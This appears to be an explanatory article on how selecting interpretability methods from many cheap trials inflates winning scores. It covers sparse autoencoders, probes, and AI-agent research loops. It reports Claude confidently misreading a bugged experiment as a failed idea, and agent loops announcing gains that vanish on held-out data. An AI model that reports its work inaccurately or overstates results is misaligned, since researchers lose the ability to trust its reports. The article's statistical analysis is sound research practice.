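# False discovery when interpretability methods are chosen from many cheap trials

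## Interpretability methods, their scores, and why trials are cheap

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. Much of the work is building tools that turn a network's internal numbers into something a person can understand. To improve a tool, a researcher varies its design, scores each version on a benchmark and keeps the highest-scoring one.

Suppose a team scores a hundred versions of such a tool and publishes the best one, which beats the standard version by two points. Some of that gain may come from a better design, but some probably comes from luck. Scores vary with accidents such as which texts the benchmark happened to sample, and the top version out of a hundred is likely to have benefited from them. Even if all hundred versions were equally good, one would still finish first. Nobody can tell from the published score how much of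 the gain came from luck.

We call each version in this story a candidate. A trial is training and scoring a candidate once. The search is the whole sequence of trials that ends in a winner, whether people or an AI agent decide what to try next.

### Sparse autoencoders

When a language model processes text, every layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A single activation seldom represents a single idea. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) summarise the usual explanation in *SynthSAEBench*: a model represents concepts, or "features", as directions in the space of activations, and it fits in more features than the space has dimensions because the directions overlap a little. Researchers call this superposition.

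A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much smaller network that tries to pull the overlapping features apart. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer vector h. The entries of h are the latents, and for any given input most of them are zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions of the few latents that are active, each weighted by how strongly it is active. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic form, which in slightly simplified notation is:

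h = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vh + c

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, the gap between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second term grows with the total size of the latents, and λ sets the weight given to sparsity relative to accuracy. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. Papers usually report the average number of active latents per input, called L0. Researchers hope that each latent will respond to one recognisable thing, such as French text or the mention of a profession, even though the SAE is trained without labels for them.

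"Architecture" has a loose meaning in this literature. Karvonen and colleagues sort the proposed improvements into changes to the network's structure, to its activation function and to its loss, and papers call the results of all three architectures. Four of them come up constantly:

- TopK, from Gao, la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keeps the k largest latents for each input and zeroes the rest, so it needs no sparsity penalty.
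- BatchTopK, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, applies the same limit across a whole batch of inputs, so a complex input can use more latents than a simple one.
- JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, zeroes any latent that falls below a threshold, and training sets the thresholds.
- Matryoshka, from Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trains nested SAEs of increasing size inside one another, each of which must reconstruct the input by itself.

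Each of these also requires choosing settings such as the number of latents (the width), the target L0 and the learning rate. Karvonen and colleagues compared seven architectures at three widths, aiming at six L0 values each. A full grid of that kind contains 126 SAEs for a single language model. Any evaluation of an architecture also depends a good deal on the settings chosen for it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites a synthetic experiment in which TopK recovered 98.4% of the known features with k at 20 and 23.4% with k at 50.

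### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear version to study what a network's layers contribute. The researcher collects activations from inputs with known labels, such as harmful and harmless requests, and trains the classifier to predict the label. A common linear probe multiplies each token's activation vector by a vector of weights, averages the results over the text and compares the average with a threshold. High accuracy suggests that the activations carry the information, but it does not show that the model uses it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that researchers still need to think carefully about what they can conclude from the information's presence.

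Probes also have a practical use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. This work informed the probes now running in user-facing versions of Gemini. Probes are appealing because they are cheap to run. The language model computes its activations anyway, so the only extra expense is the probe itself, whereas having a second language model read every request could double the bill.

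Because a probe takes little compute to train, it is easy to train many of them. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained probes to detect whether a model was in a test or in real use. It trained one on each of 80 layers for each of six datasets, 480 probes in all, and kept the best-scoring of the 80 probes for each dataset for further testing.

### Scores that stand in for interpretability

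Researchers can count a probe's mistakes by comparing its predictions with labels, but an SAE is meant to recover the features a language model really uses, and nobody has a list of those. Researchers therefore use proxy metrics for SAEs, which are scores they can compute as a substitute for measuring interpretability directly.

The oldest proxy is reconstruction accuracy at a given level of sparsity, which is roughly what the training loss already measures. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE of infinite width could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active latent and explain nothing. They also describe a more ordinary failure called feature absorption. Everything red is coloured, so an SAE with one latent for "red" and another for "coloured" must activate both on a red object. An SAE whose second latent means "coloured, except red" activates only one,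 so it scores better on sparsity but is harder for a person to understand.

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench, a suite of eight metrics. Some test whether single latents match concepts that people have labelled. Others test how well a language model can describe what a latent responds to, how faithfully the reconstruction preserves the original model's behaviour, and whether editing one concept leaves the others alone. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) calls SAEBench the de facto standard but finds several of its metrics noisier than the field assumes. The metrics often disagree. Matryoshka SAEs were slightly behind on the old trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction but did best on five of the eight metrics, especially at the sparsity levels people normally use. Karvonen and colleagues decline to merge the eight into a single score because any weighting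 would be arbitrary. That seems right, but it also gives a new design eight chances to come out ahead.

SynthSAEBench deals with the missing list of features in another way, by defining the features in advance. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a synthetic model, a program that generates artificial activations from 16,384 features they defined, each a direction in a 768-dimensional space. For each activation, the program randomly chooses which features are present, about 34 on average, and adds up their directions. Some features form hierarchies, so that "golden retriever" can appear only where "dog" does, and some tend to occur together. Because the program records which features it used, a researcher can check an SAE's latents directly against them. One of the main scores is F1, which combines the fraction of a latent's activations that are correct with the fraction of its feature's appearances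 that it detects; a perfect latent scores 1.

The best SAE in the original comparison, a Matryoshka, reached an F1 of about 0.88. Simple supervised probes, trained on the same activations with the right answers, reached 0.974. The comparison also gives the clearest evidence that good reconstruction can be a misleading sign that an SAE has found the true features. Matching Pursuit, a variant that chooses its latents one after another, reconstructed the activations best of the five architectures but matched the true features poorly.

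With five training runs per setting, scores on SynthSAEBench varied so little that the spread was not visible on the graph for most architectures. But the F1 score, though exact for the synthetic model, is only a proxy for how well an architecture would work on a language model. Every feature in the synthetic model is a straight direction by design, and the benchmark's makers acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly those features correlate. They present the benchmark as a complement to tests on real models. An architecture that fails on it is unlikely to succeed on a language model, but one that succeeds on it may still fail there.

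### Data splits, seeds and false discoveries

Machine learning researchers normally divide their data into three parts to avoid being misled by a score. They fit the method on training data, compare versions and choose settings on validation data, and measure the chosen version on test data, which played no part in making or choosing it. Kramár and colleagues put no prompt in more than one part. They set each probe's decision threshold on validation data and reported errors on test data, which included long prompts of a kind absent from the training data.

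Whether data counts as test data depends on how people use it. For example, one SAEBench metric trains small probes on 4,000 examples per task and scores them on 1,000 test examples. This split works for evaluating a single SAE, but a researcher who scores a hundred SAEs on those 1,000 examples and keeps the best has used them as validation data. It therefore helps to name data by role. The search set is the data used to compare candidates. A holdout is data kept out of training and used to check candidates, sometimes repeatedly. Confirmation data are data, seeds or models that have not influenced any decision in the search and are used only once, at the end.

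Seeds are on that list because much of the luck in a score comes from them. A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator, and the same seed reproduces the same "random" choices. Training uses a seed to set the initial weights and the order of the data, so training the same design from a second seed produces a slightly different SAE with a slightly different score. This variation is training-seed noise. Evaluation also uses randomness, for example to pick which latents to examine, so one fixed SAE can get different scores from different seeds. This is reseed noise. Karvonen and colleagues required SAEBench's metrics to be deterministic so that other people could reproduce a result. Fixing the seed achieves that, but the score still depends partly on luck, and repeating the evaluation with the same seed will never reveal it. When Chanin trained four similar SAE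 variants from three seeds each, several metrics ranked a different variant first for each seed.

The null hypothesis here is that a candidate is no better than the standard version. A statistical test estimates how often noise alone would produce a lead at least as large as the observed one. If this would happen rarely, by convention less than 5% of the time, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis and announces an improvement. A false discovery is an announced improvement for which the null hypothesis was true. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false discoveries among all announced improvements.

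The share of announced improvements that are false can be far above 5%. If a search has a hundred candidates and ten are truly better than the standard, a decent test might detect eight of the ten. It will also pass about 5% of the other ninety, which is four or five. More than a third of the announced improvements are then false, even though the test worked as designed.

It is still reasonable to try many versions and keep the best. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes from many seeds, selected among them using validation data, and found that the selected probes also did better on test data. Selection can find a better method, but the score used to select it is a poor guide to how much better it is.

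### The price of a trial and the price of a check

Can, Karvonen and colleagues (2024) announced the suite in a forum post also titled *SAEBench*. In a comment on the post, Adam Karvonen wrote that an SAE training run often costs around $1, so AI agents could afford to test many ideas, and that improving SAEs might be a good early target for automated research. When asked for details, he said the $1 covered six SAEs with about 16,000 latents each, one at each of six sparsity levels, trained on activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, over 200 million tokens. The price includes running the language model to produce the activations, so reusing saved activations costs less.

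SynthSAEBench needs no language model. Training one SAE on it takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single H100, a data-centre graphics processor, so training a hundred candidates takes 25 to 33 hours. An agent can run a good part of them overnight. Before agents, the number of trials depended heavily on how much code a person could write and how often they remembered to check the results. Kramár and colleagues have already used AlphaEvolve, an automated system, for part of their search for better probe designs.

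A careful check on a real language model takes much more compute. Karvonen and colleagues report that the full SAEBench suite takes about 110 minutes for one SAE with 16,000 latents on a consumer graphics card, after two and a half hours of one-off setup. They advise training each new method and a comparable baseline at several sparsity levels, and noise makes it necessary to run several seeds at each level. Comparing one candidate with one baseline at six sparsity levels, with five seeds each, requires 60 SAEs and about 110 hours of evaluation. Wider SAEs and longer training add to this. Chanin trained the SAEs in one comparison on 1.5 billion tokens each, more than seven times as many as in the $1 run. Properly evaluating a single change of architecture on a real language model can cost over $1,000 in compute. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that running enough seeds to overcome SAEBench's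 noise is often too expensive to be feasible.

The two dollar figures cover different work, since the $1 run excludes the evaluation and the repeats. Still, $1,000 buys either one careful check or about a thousand small training runs, and only the training runs produce new candidates. A search that spends its budget on training runs will end with many scores and hardly any repeat measurements of the top-scoring candidate.

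## How choosing the best of many trials inflates the winning score

The number of candidates the team tried and the noise in a single score are enough to calculate how much luck to expect in the winning score.

### If no candidate is better than the baseline

Call the standard version the baseline. A candidate's measured gain over it is

measured gain = true gain + noise

where the noise averages zero and has standard deviation s. Suppose to begin with that the noise follows a normal distribution, that one candidate's noise has nothing to do with another's, and that the team knows the baseline's score exactly.

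If every true gain is zero, the measured gains are all noise, and the winner is the candidate with the largest error. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the average size of that error as m(K) × s, where K is the number of candidates and m(K) is the average of the largest of K draws from a standard normal distribution. A single draw exceeds 2.33 about one time in a hundred, so the largest of a hundred draws should be near 2.33, and it averages 2.51. The average is 1.54 for ten draws and 3.24 for a thousand. A common shortcut, √(2 ln K), gives 3.03 for a hundred draws, which is too high.

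The inflation grows quickly over the first few candidates and slowly after that. The best of ten worthless candidates already shows an apparent gain of one and a half standard deviations, and going from ten candidates to a thousand only doubles it.

Spurious correlation removal, one of the SAEBench metrics, gives a realistic value for s. When Chanin re-ran it on one fixed SAE with different seeds, the scores averaged 0.174 with a standard deviation of 0.008. (Training-seed noise would add to this; a later section covers how to measure s properly.) With s at 0.008, the best of a hundred candidates that are really no better than the baseline will beat it by 0.020 on average. On a score of 0.174, that is an improvement of more than 11%, which could be mistaken for a real one.

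In small searches, assuming normal noise does not greatly understate the inflation. Limits tabulated in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) imply that the inflation for ten independent, equally noisy candidates cannot exceed about 2.07 × s, whatever the shape of the noise, compared with 1.54 × s for normal noise. The gap widens in larger searches, but only very unusual noise reaches the limit.

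### If some candidates are better

Now let the true gains differ too, with standard deviation t around an average of zero. The measured gains then spread out by √(t² + s²), and the winner's average lead is m(K) times that. Only part of the spread comes from real differences, and the expected true share of the winner's lead is

t² / (t² + s²)

Multiplying a measured lead by this share is called shrinkage. When t is 0.004 and s is 0.008, the share is 16/80, or one fifth.

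| Candidates | Winner's lead if all are worthless | Winner's lead if true gains vary | What that winner is really worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.0028 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.0045 |
| 1,000 | 0.026 | 0.029 | 0.0058 |

In the search of a hundred candidates, the winner scores 0.022, but its true value is 0.0045. Noise accounts for about four fifths of the score, so a team that publishes 0.022 overstates the true value about fivefold. The search still helped, because a candidate picked at random would have a true value of zero on average. A team that discards the winner because its score is inflated loses a real gain of 0.0045. With noise-free scores, the search would have found a candidate with a true value of about 0.010.

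The table can also help a team decide how to use its budget. Running 900 more trials raises the winner's apparent lead by 0.0065 but its true worth by only 0.0013. If the team instead tries only 25 candidates and scores each four times, s halves, the winner's apparent lead is 0.011, and its true worth is 0.0056. This gives a better candidate and a less misleading score than scoring 100 candidates once each, assuming that scoring uses most of the budget and that repeats average the noise away.

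The share applies to the winner's lead over the average candidate, which may be worse than the baseline. If the typical change to a well-tuned SAE lowers its score by 0.005, the winner of a hundred candidates shows a gain of about 0.017 over the baseline but is actually slightly worse than it.

Smith and Winkler named this effect the "optimizer's curse" in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. They recommended the same kind of remedy, a Bayesian adjustment that pulls each estimate towards what was expected beforehand. In their example with three equally good options, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by 0.85 standard deviations on average, which is m(3). Real differences between the options reduce this shortfall, but by less than the paper first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) attributed the mistake to an error in their simulation in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*. When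 the true values are one standard deviation apart, the average shortfall is 0.54, not 0.22.

Shrinkage works tolerably well in practice. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested it on language models that rewrite their own instructions, four rewrites at a time. They picked the best of each four on a small set of items, then measured it again on items not used in the choice. With 16 items in the first set, the winner's true advantage over its group was between 1% and 51% of the advantage first measured, depending on the model and task. The shrinkage formula predicted that share with an average error of about 0.06 across nine settings and several set sizes. It overestimated the share when a few rewrites failed catastrophically. The formula would probably have the same problem in an SAE search, because a few collapsed training runs will inflate any estimate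 of t and make the winner look more trustworthy than it is.

### Shared noise, unequal noise and an unlucky baseline

Candidates in a real search are rarely independent. If a team scores them all on the same test items, an unusually easy set of items raises every score and does not change the ranking. When the noise of any two candidates has correlation ρ, the inflation from choosing the best falls to m(K) × s × √(1 − ρ). With ρ at 0.5, the inflation for the hundred worthless candidates is 0.014 instead of 0.020. If the team scores the baseline on different items, the shared error enters the comparison.

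Viakhirev and colleagues measured how much it helps to score every candidate on the same items. In one test, eight configurations of a 7-billion-parameter language model competed on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, with a budget of 64 scored items. When each configuration had eight separate items, the winning score exceeded the accuracy of the truly best configuration by 18.9 percentage points. When all eight shared the same 64 items, the excess was 3.1 points, and the chosen configuration was also closer to the best one available. Across all their tests, sharing items reduced the excess by a median factor of 4.9. Part of the benefit comes from having more items per candidate. Each configuration in the MMLU-Pro test had eight times as many, which by itself would cut the noise by a factor of 2.8. Sharing the items also helps because the candidates' errors then tend to be correlated.

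Unequal noise has the opposite effect. A candidate with a noisier score is more likely to finish first or last. Suppose that, of a hundred worthless candidates, ninety have noise of 0.008 and ten have noise of 0.016, perhaps because their training is less stable. The winner will come from those ten in about two searches in three. Choosing the highest score is therefore a poor rule when noise levels differ. Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations*, discuss a simple alternative from earlier work, which is to subtract from each score a penalty proportional to its noise and then choose the highest.

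The baseline's own score deserves more care than it usually gets, because it enters every comparison. If the team scores the baseline once and the result is 0.008 too low, all hundred candidates gain 0.008 and the best appears to beat it by 0.028. Running more trials does not reduce this error. The error also makes false positives occur together. Suppose a test correctly allows for noise in both scores and passes 5% of worthless candidates on average. It passes 9% of them when the baseline's score is one standard deviation too low, and 37% when it is two standard deviations too low. A researcher who sees a third of all candidates beat the baseline may conclude that the idea is robust, when the baseline's score was only too low by chance. Averaging sixteen scores of the baseline cuts its error to a quarter, and the team needs to do this only once.

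### When selection decides which method looks best

Besides inflating the reported score, choosing the best of many trials can make the chosen method worse and put rival methods in the wrong order. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) showed this by comparing two versions of a classifier on thirteen benchmark datasets. One version had a single scale setting for all input features, and the other had a separate setting for each. The flexible version contains the simple one as a special case, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse.

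The flexible version lost on most of the datasets. On one about heart disease, it had the better tuning score but got 22.8% of test cases wrong, against 16.7% for the simple version. In a synthetic example where Cawley and Talbot could compute the true error, that error fell for the first 30 to 40 tuning steps, then rose while the tuning score kept improving. The table above shows no such reversal because it assumes that the thousandth candidate comes from the same population as the tenth. But continued tuning on a noisy score moves the search into regions where the typical candidate is worse.

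The error in comparing methods was just as large. Three classifiers performed almost identically under a strict procedure that repeated the tuning from scratch for every split of the data. Many published studies had used a shortcut, tuning on the first five splits and reusing the median settings for all of them. Tuning one of the three classifiers with this shortcut made it score significantly better than the other two. On the heart data, the shortcut improved the result by a full percentage point, while the three classifiers differed by 0.14 points under the strict procedure. The shortcut helped most when the tuning score was noisiest. It is therefore unfair to compare a new SAE architecture tuned over fifty settings with a baseline run at its published defaults, even if both are evaluated the same way at the end.

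### Private variants on a public leaderboard

The best-known recent dispute about this kind of selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a website that rates language models by having visitors vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies tested many unreleased variants there and published only the one they preferred. The researchers counted ten private variants from Google, and 27 from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4 (43 including the site's leaderboard for vision models).

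To see what a provider could gain, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The researchers also ran a simulation but reported its results inconsistently. One passage gives a lift of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, and another gives about 100 points from testing ten.

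*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, from the site's operator, LMArena, argues that the simulated lift depends entirely on the variance its critics chose, and that the two copies' scores lie within each other's margins of error. In LMArena's own simulation, testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes produced a lift of about 11 points, which faded as new votes came in. A technical note on LMArena's side, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the critics' simulation mixes real differences between variants with sampling noise, and that helping a company find its best variant is part of a benchmark's job.

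The note is right to separate t from s, in the terms used here, because a simulation that draws variants of different quality cannot show how much of the winner's lead is illusory. But the noise was not trivial in the experiment with the two copies. Their margins of roughly ±21 points, read as 95% intervals, imply a standard deviation of about 11. If 27 equally good variants had scores that noisy, the best would read about 22 points too high. LMArena's figure of 11 points for 50 variants implies a standard deviation of only about 5.

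LMArena's strongest point is that votes cast after a model is chosen carry no selection bias. If a provider tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena plans to label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes have arrived. Interpretability benchmarks have no comparable stream of new data, so an SAE that scored well by chance on a fixed test set keeps that score until someone deliberately measures it again.

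### How many of the announced improvements are false

Some searches announce every candidate that passes a significance test, not just the winner. In the earlier example of a hundred candidates, more than a third of such announcements were false, and small changes to a mature method probably face longer odds. Take 200 candidates of which 10 are truly better, with a test that detects half of the real improvements and passes 5% of the worthless candidates. It finds

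10 × 0.5 = 5 real improvements

190 × 0.05 = 9.5 false ones

About two thirds of the announced improvements are false.

The five real improvements also look larger than they are. If the test detects an improvement half the time, its threshold equals the improvement's true size, so a candidate passes only when noise raises its measured gain. With a one-sided test, the measured gains of those that pass average about one and a half times the true gain.

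A stricter threshold alone helps only partly. At 1%, the false finds drop to 1.9, but the real ones drop to about 2.5, so 43% of the announcements are still false. Combining the 1% threshold with four measurements of each candidate recovers most of the lost detections, giving 8.3 real improvements and 1.9 false ones. A later section covers formal corrections for choosing a threshold to suit the number of trials.

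### Searches that build on their own winners

An AI agent improving a method usually works in rounds, rather than trying a hundred candidates in parallel and stopping. In each round, it proposes a few changes and keeps the best one if it beats the current version, or incumbent. An incumbent chosen this way is a past winner, so its recorded score is inflated like any other winner's.

Suppose the incumbent is the winner from the table, with a recorded score of 0.022 and a true value of 0.0045. A new candidate has a true value of 0.010, more than twice as high, but must score above 0.022 to replace the incumbent. That requires more than 0.012 of good luck, which happens about one time in fifteen. If the agent scored both again on fresh data, the better candidate would come out ahead about 69% of the time. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in, because the incumbent's past luck acts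 as a hidden threshold that later candidates must clear. The threshold is lower if later candidates resemble the incumbent closely enough to share its luck.

Inflated scores can also let bad changes in. A change that makes the method worse by one standard deviation of the noise will still beat an incumbent whose score equals its true performance about 16% of the time. When it does, it will appear to be an improvement of about half a standard deviation on average. Hu and Tang prove that if all proposals are equally harmful and the loop draws fresh test items every round, the method gets steadily worse while every accepted change registers as a gain. If the loop reuses the same items, the hidden threshold applies and may block some of those harmful changes along with the good ones.

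Hu and Tang ran such loops for 20 rounds with Qwen models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. In each round, the model received its current instruction and some mistakes, then wrote four new versions. The best version replaced the current instruction if it scored higher on a reused selection set of 16, 64 or 256 items. Hu and Tang tracked the real effect on 600 held-out items. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 intents (Banking77), and school mathematics (GSM8K). An agent that edits an SAE's training code and keeps whatever scores higher selects changes in the same way, although these experiments did not involve interpretability.

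The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites beat the current best instruction, depending on the setting. In the main study, which Hu and Tang planned in writing before running it, the final selection score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points when the selection set had 16 items and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. On Banking77, selection scores in the 16-item loops rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6.

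Loops that started from an already competent instruction did worse, and they more closely resemble research on a mature method. Over eight runs with 16 items, the average recorded gains for a newer Qwen model were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while the held-out changes were −1.5 and +0.2.

Established tools for tuning prompts had the same problem. GEPA evolves instructions and returns the one with the best validation score. On Banking77 with 16 validation items, it reported a gain of 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2 points. With 256 items, its reported and real gains differed by at most 3 points. Yet GEPA did not find better instructions with the larger set, because smaller evaluations let it try about ten times as many instructions.

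The evidence for lock-in is suggestive. With 16 items, the measured gains from changes accepted in the first round, against an incumbent with no history of selection, were 9.1 points too high, close to the 9.0 given by the statistical model. For changes accepted later, against incumbents that had already won on the same items, the measured gains were 5.2 points too high, compared with 9.7 in the model without lock-in. A hidden threshold would produce that pattern, but the experiment does not isolate the cause. It is also unclear whether lock-in does harm. In a small test with three runs per arm, drawing new selection items every round removed the incumbent's advantage from earlier luck, and the loop accepted twice as many changes. More of them were harmful, and the final gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3.

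### Stricter rules for accepting a winner

A stricter rule should help if accepting any higher-scoring candidate lets in so much noise. Hu and Tang compared several alternatives with "greedy" acceptance, which keeps the best candidate whenever its measured gain is above zero. The table shows the difference in final held-out gain when the selection set had 16 items.

| Rule | When it replaces the incumbent | Held-out gain compared with greedy |
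|---|---|---|
| McNemar test | The items on which the two versions differ favour the candidate at the 5% level | 7.4 and 12.3 points lower on TREC for the two models |
| Select-then-confirm | The candidate wins on one half of the items and beats the incumbent on the other half | 1.6 points lower on average |
| Bayes gate | The shrunken gain, calibrated on an earlier pilot run, is above zero | 2.1 points lower on average |

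None of the three rules beat greedy acceptance overall, though the average differences for select-then-confirm and the Bayes gate could be chance. With 16 items, the McNemar test hardly ever accepted a change. This hurt results on TREC, where there was a lot of improvement to find, but not on Banking77, where there was little. A fourth rule, PACE, accumulates evidence item by item until the evidence passes a set limit. Hu and Tang tried it only on single decisions, where it too rarely accepted a change on 16 items because it needs at least eight more wins than losses.

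On single decisions with fresh items, the stricter rules looked better. The average greedy decision with 16 items lowered accuracy by 0.47 points, and the Bayes gate did 0.77 points better than that, mainly because it accepted changes 8% of the time, compared with 44% for the greedy rule. More than half of the changes it accepted were still harmful. The advantage disappeared over whole runs, where the same items were reused every round.

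A loop that needs a good final product can afford some bad acceptances if it also catches the rare large improvement. A paper that announces each accepted change as a discovery cannot, so these results are no argument for greedy acceptance in published claims. Nor did strict acceptance make the final score trustworthy. Under select-then-confirm with 16 items, the selection score still ended 10 to 18 points above held-out accuracy, since the half used for confirming was reused round after round. (Reuse of this kind has a theory of its own, which a later section takes up.)

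Hu and Tang estimated the gain more accurately without changing the search loop. They scored the starting instruction and the loop's leading instruction from late in the search on 64 items the loop had never used, which took about a tenth of the computation of a 16-item search. This removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. The average true gain in those runs was only 6.2 points, so even 64 fresh items could not reliably distinguish a typical improvement from none.

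## What happened when agents searched for better methods

Hu and Tang's loops rewrote short instructions, which take little compute to test. During 2026, several teams let AI agents run the same kind of search on SAE designs, probe architectures and training methods. The teams published enough detail to compare the scores reached during each search with the results of later checks.

### Claude's search for a better sparse autoencoder

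In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (March 2026), Chanin described asking Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 to raise SAE scores on SynthSAEBench. A script repeatedly gave Claude the same instruction. Each time, Claude ran a "research sprint" in which it picked an idea, wrote the code, trained an SAE and wrote a report that it could read in later sprints. Chanin occasionally added ideas to the task file or removed them.

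F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight. Within another day it reached 0.97, matching the supervised probes that had served as the benchmark's ceiling. A second score, the average cosine similarity between the SAE's directions and the true ones, rose from 0.78 to 0.84. That score probably cannot go much above 0.87, because the SAEs had only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features. Chanin got 0.87 by training a decoder of that size on the correct feature activations.

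The final design combined five changes.

| Change | What it does | Who thought of it |
|---|---|---|
| Decreasing k | Starts training with more active latents and reduces them to the target | Claude found the option in Chanin's code |
| Detached inner levels | Trains each inner level of a Matryoshka SAE on its own error and the full SAE's, ignoring the levels between | Chanin hinted at an option in the code |
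| LISTA encoder | Corrects the first choice of latents once | Claude |
| TERM loss | Gives more weight to inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly | Claude, from a paper on rare concepts |
| Sorting by frequency | Moves the latents that activate most often into the inner Matryoshka levels | Chanin |

The LISTA encoder impressed Chanin most. Claude found a 2010 paper, *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, that trains a network to imitate a classical algorithm for finding sparse codes by repeated correction. An ordinary SAE encoder chooses its latents in one pass. Because the directions overlap, a strongly present feature can also activate the latents of its neighbours. Claude's encoder makes a first choice, works out what that choice leaves unexplained, and chooses again. In the notation used earlier for the basic SAE:

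h₁ = BatchTopK(W(x − c) + b)

r = (x − c) − Vh₁

h₂ = BatchTopK(W(x − c) + b + 0.3 × Wr)

Here, r is the part of the activation that the first choice of latents did not reconstruct. The second pass strengthens latents that match r and weakens those that contributed too much. A single correction worked best. With more than three corrections, or with a learned value in place of 0.3, the SAE reconstructed activations better but matched the true features less closely.

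Random variation between seeds cannot explain a gain this large. Two full days of 20-minute runs on one graphics processor would make 144 trials. If all 144 candidates were no better than the baseline, the best would still beat it by about 2.6 standard deviations of the noise. A gain of 0.09 would therefore require noise with a standard deviation of about 0.035, far more than training runs on this benchmark normally vary. Noise could still explain the smallest steps, such as the TERM loss, which Chanin calls a very minor improvement.

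A more serious worry is that the design may work well only on this one synthetic model. Chanin suspects that Claude overfitted its changes to the model, and planned to test this by building a set of synthetic models with different properties.

Another researcher commented that a team of Claude agents had worked on the same task two weeks earlier and reached an F1 of 0.989 with a different solution. Their method leaves training alone and removes doubtful latents afterwards. For each active latent i, with direction dᵢ and strength hᵢ, it calculates

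scoreᵢ = dᵢ · (x − x̂) + hᵢ‖dᵢ‖²

This score measures how much of the activation lies along dᵢ after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. If the score falls below a threshold, the method sets the latent to zero, which removes about a third of the active latents. A linear probe evaluates each feature separately, without accounting for the others, which may be why the method beat the supposed ceiling. The method's inventor had not tried it on a language model.

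Chanin tried the changes from the first search on language models, with inconclusive results. The LISTA encoder seemed to break with its correction weight at 0.3, and with a smaller weight Chanin could not separate its effect from noise. One SAEBench score would rise while another fell, and the suite's noise (measured in a later section) made it hard to tell whether either score had really changed. Chanin still thinks sorting latents by frequency is almost certainly an improvement, but proving it would take many more SAEs.

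Claude did not always interpret its experiments correctly. In one sprint, a bug kept the code from testing the idea, but Claude confidently concluded that the idea did not work. Claude redid the sprint after Chanin told it to check whether the code was running. Errors like this can make a search reject good candidates as well as accept bad ones.

One of the researchers behind the Gemini probes wrote in the comments that they suspected many alleged gains from automated research are noise, because AIs can try far more ideas than people can. They pointed to a similar run by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which the last "improvement" was a change of random seed. Chanin agreed that a lot of this was probably happening in the SAE search too, but argued that a search whose results are 90% noise is still worth running if the other 10% contain a real insight.

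That is a good argument for using agents as a source of ideas, provided that somebody can afford the checks needed to find the useful ones. If one idea in ten is real and a proper check on a language model costs $1,000, finding each real improvement costs about $10,000. The argument is not a reason to believe any particular result before someone has checked it.

### AlphaEvolve and the Gemini probes

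The commenter's suspicion came from experience. Kramár and colleagues had used AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving programs, to search for probes that better detect cyberattack requests. AlphaEvolve starts with one program and uses a language model to rewrite it. It scores each new version automatically and gives the model the highest-scoring ones as examples for the next round. One large run tested about 2,500 probe architectures.

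The starting program was an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token and then takes a weighted average over the text. In very long prompts, hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens can outweigh a short harmful request in that average. The probe missed 88% of the attacks hidden in long prompts.

Early in the run, AlphaEvolve found a design close to MultiMax, which the researchers had invented themselves. MultiMax uses the highest-scoring token instead of averaging, so harmless text cannot dilute a strong signal. By the end of the run, the best program had added gates, extra penalties during training and a term for the lowest-scoring tokens.

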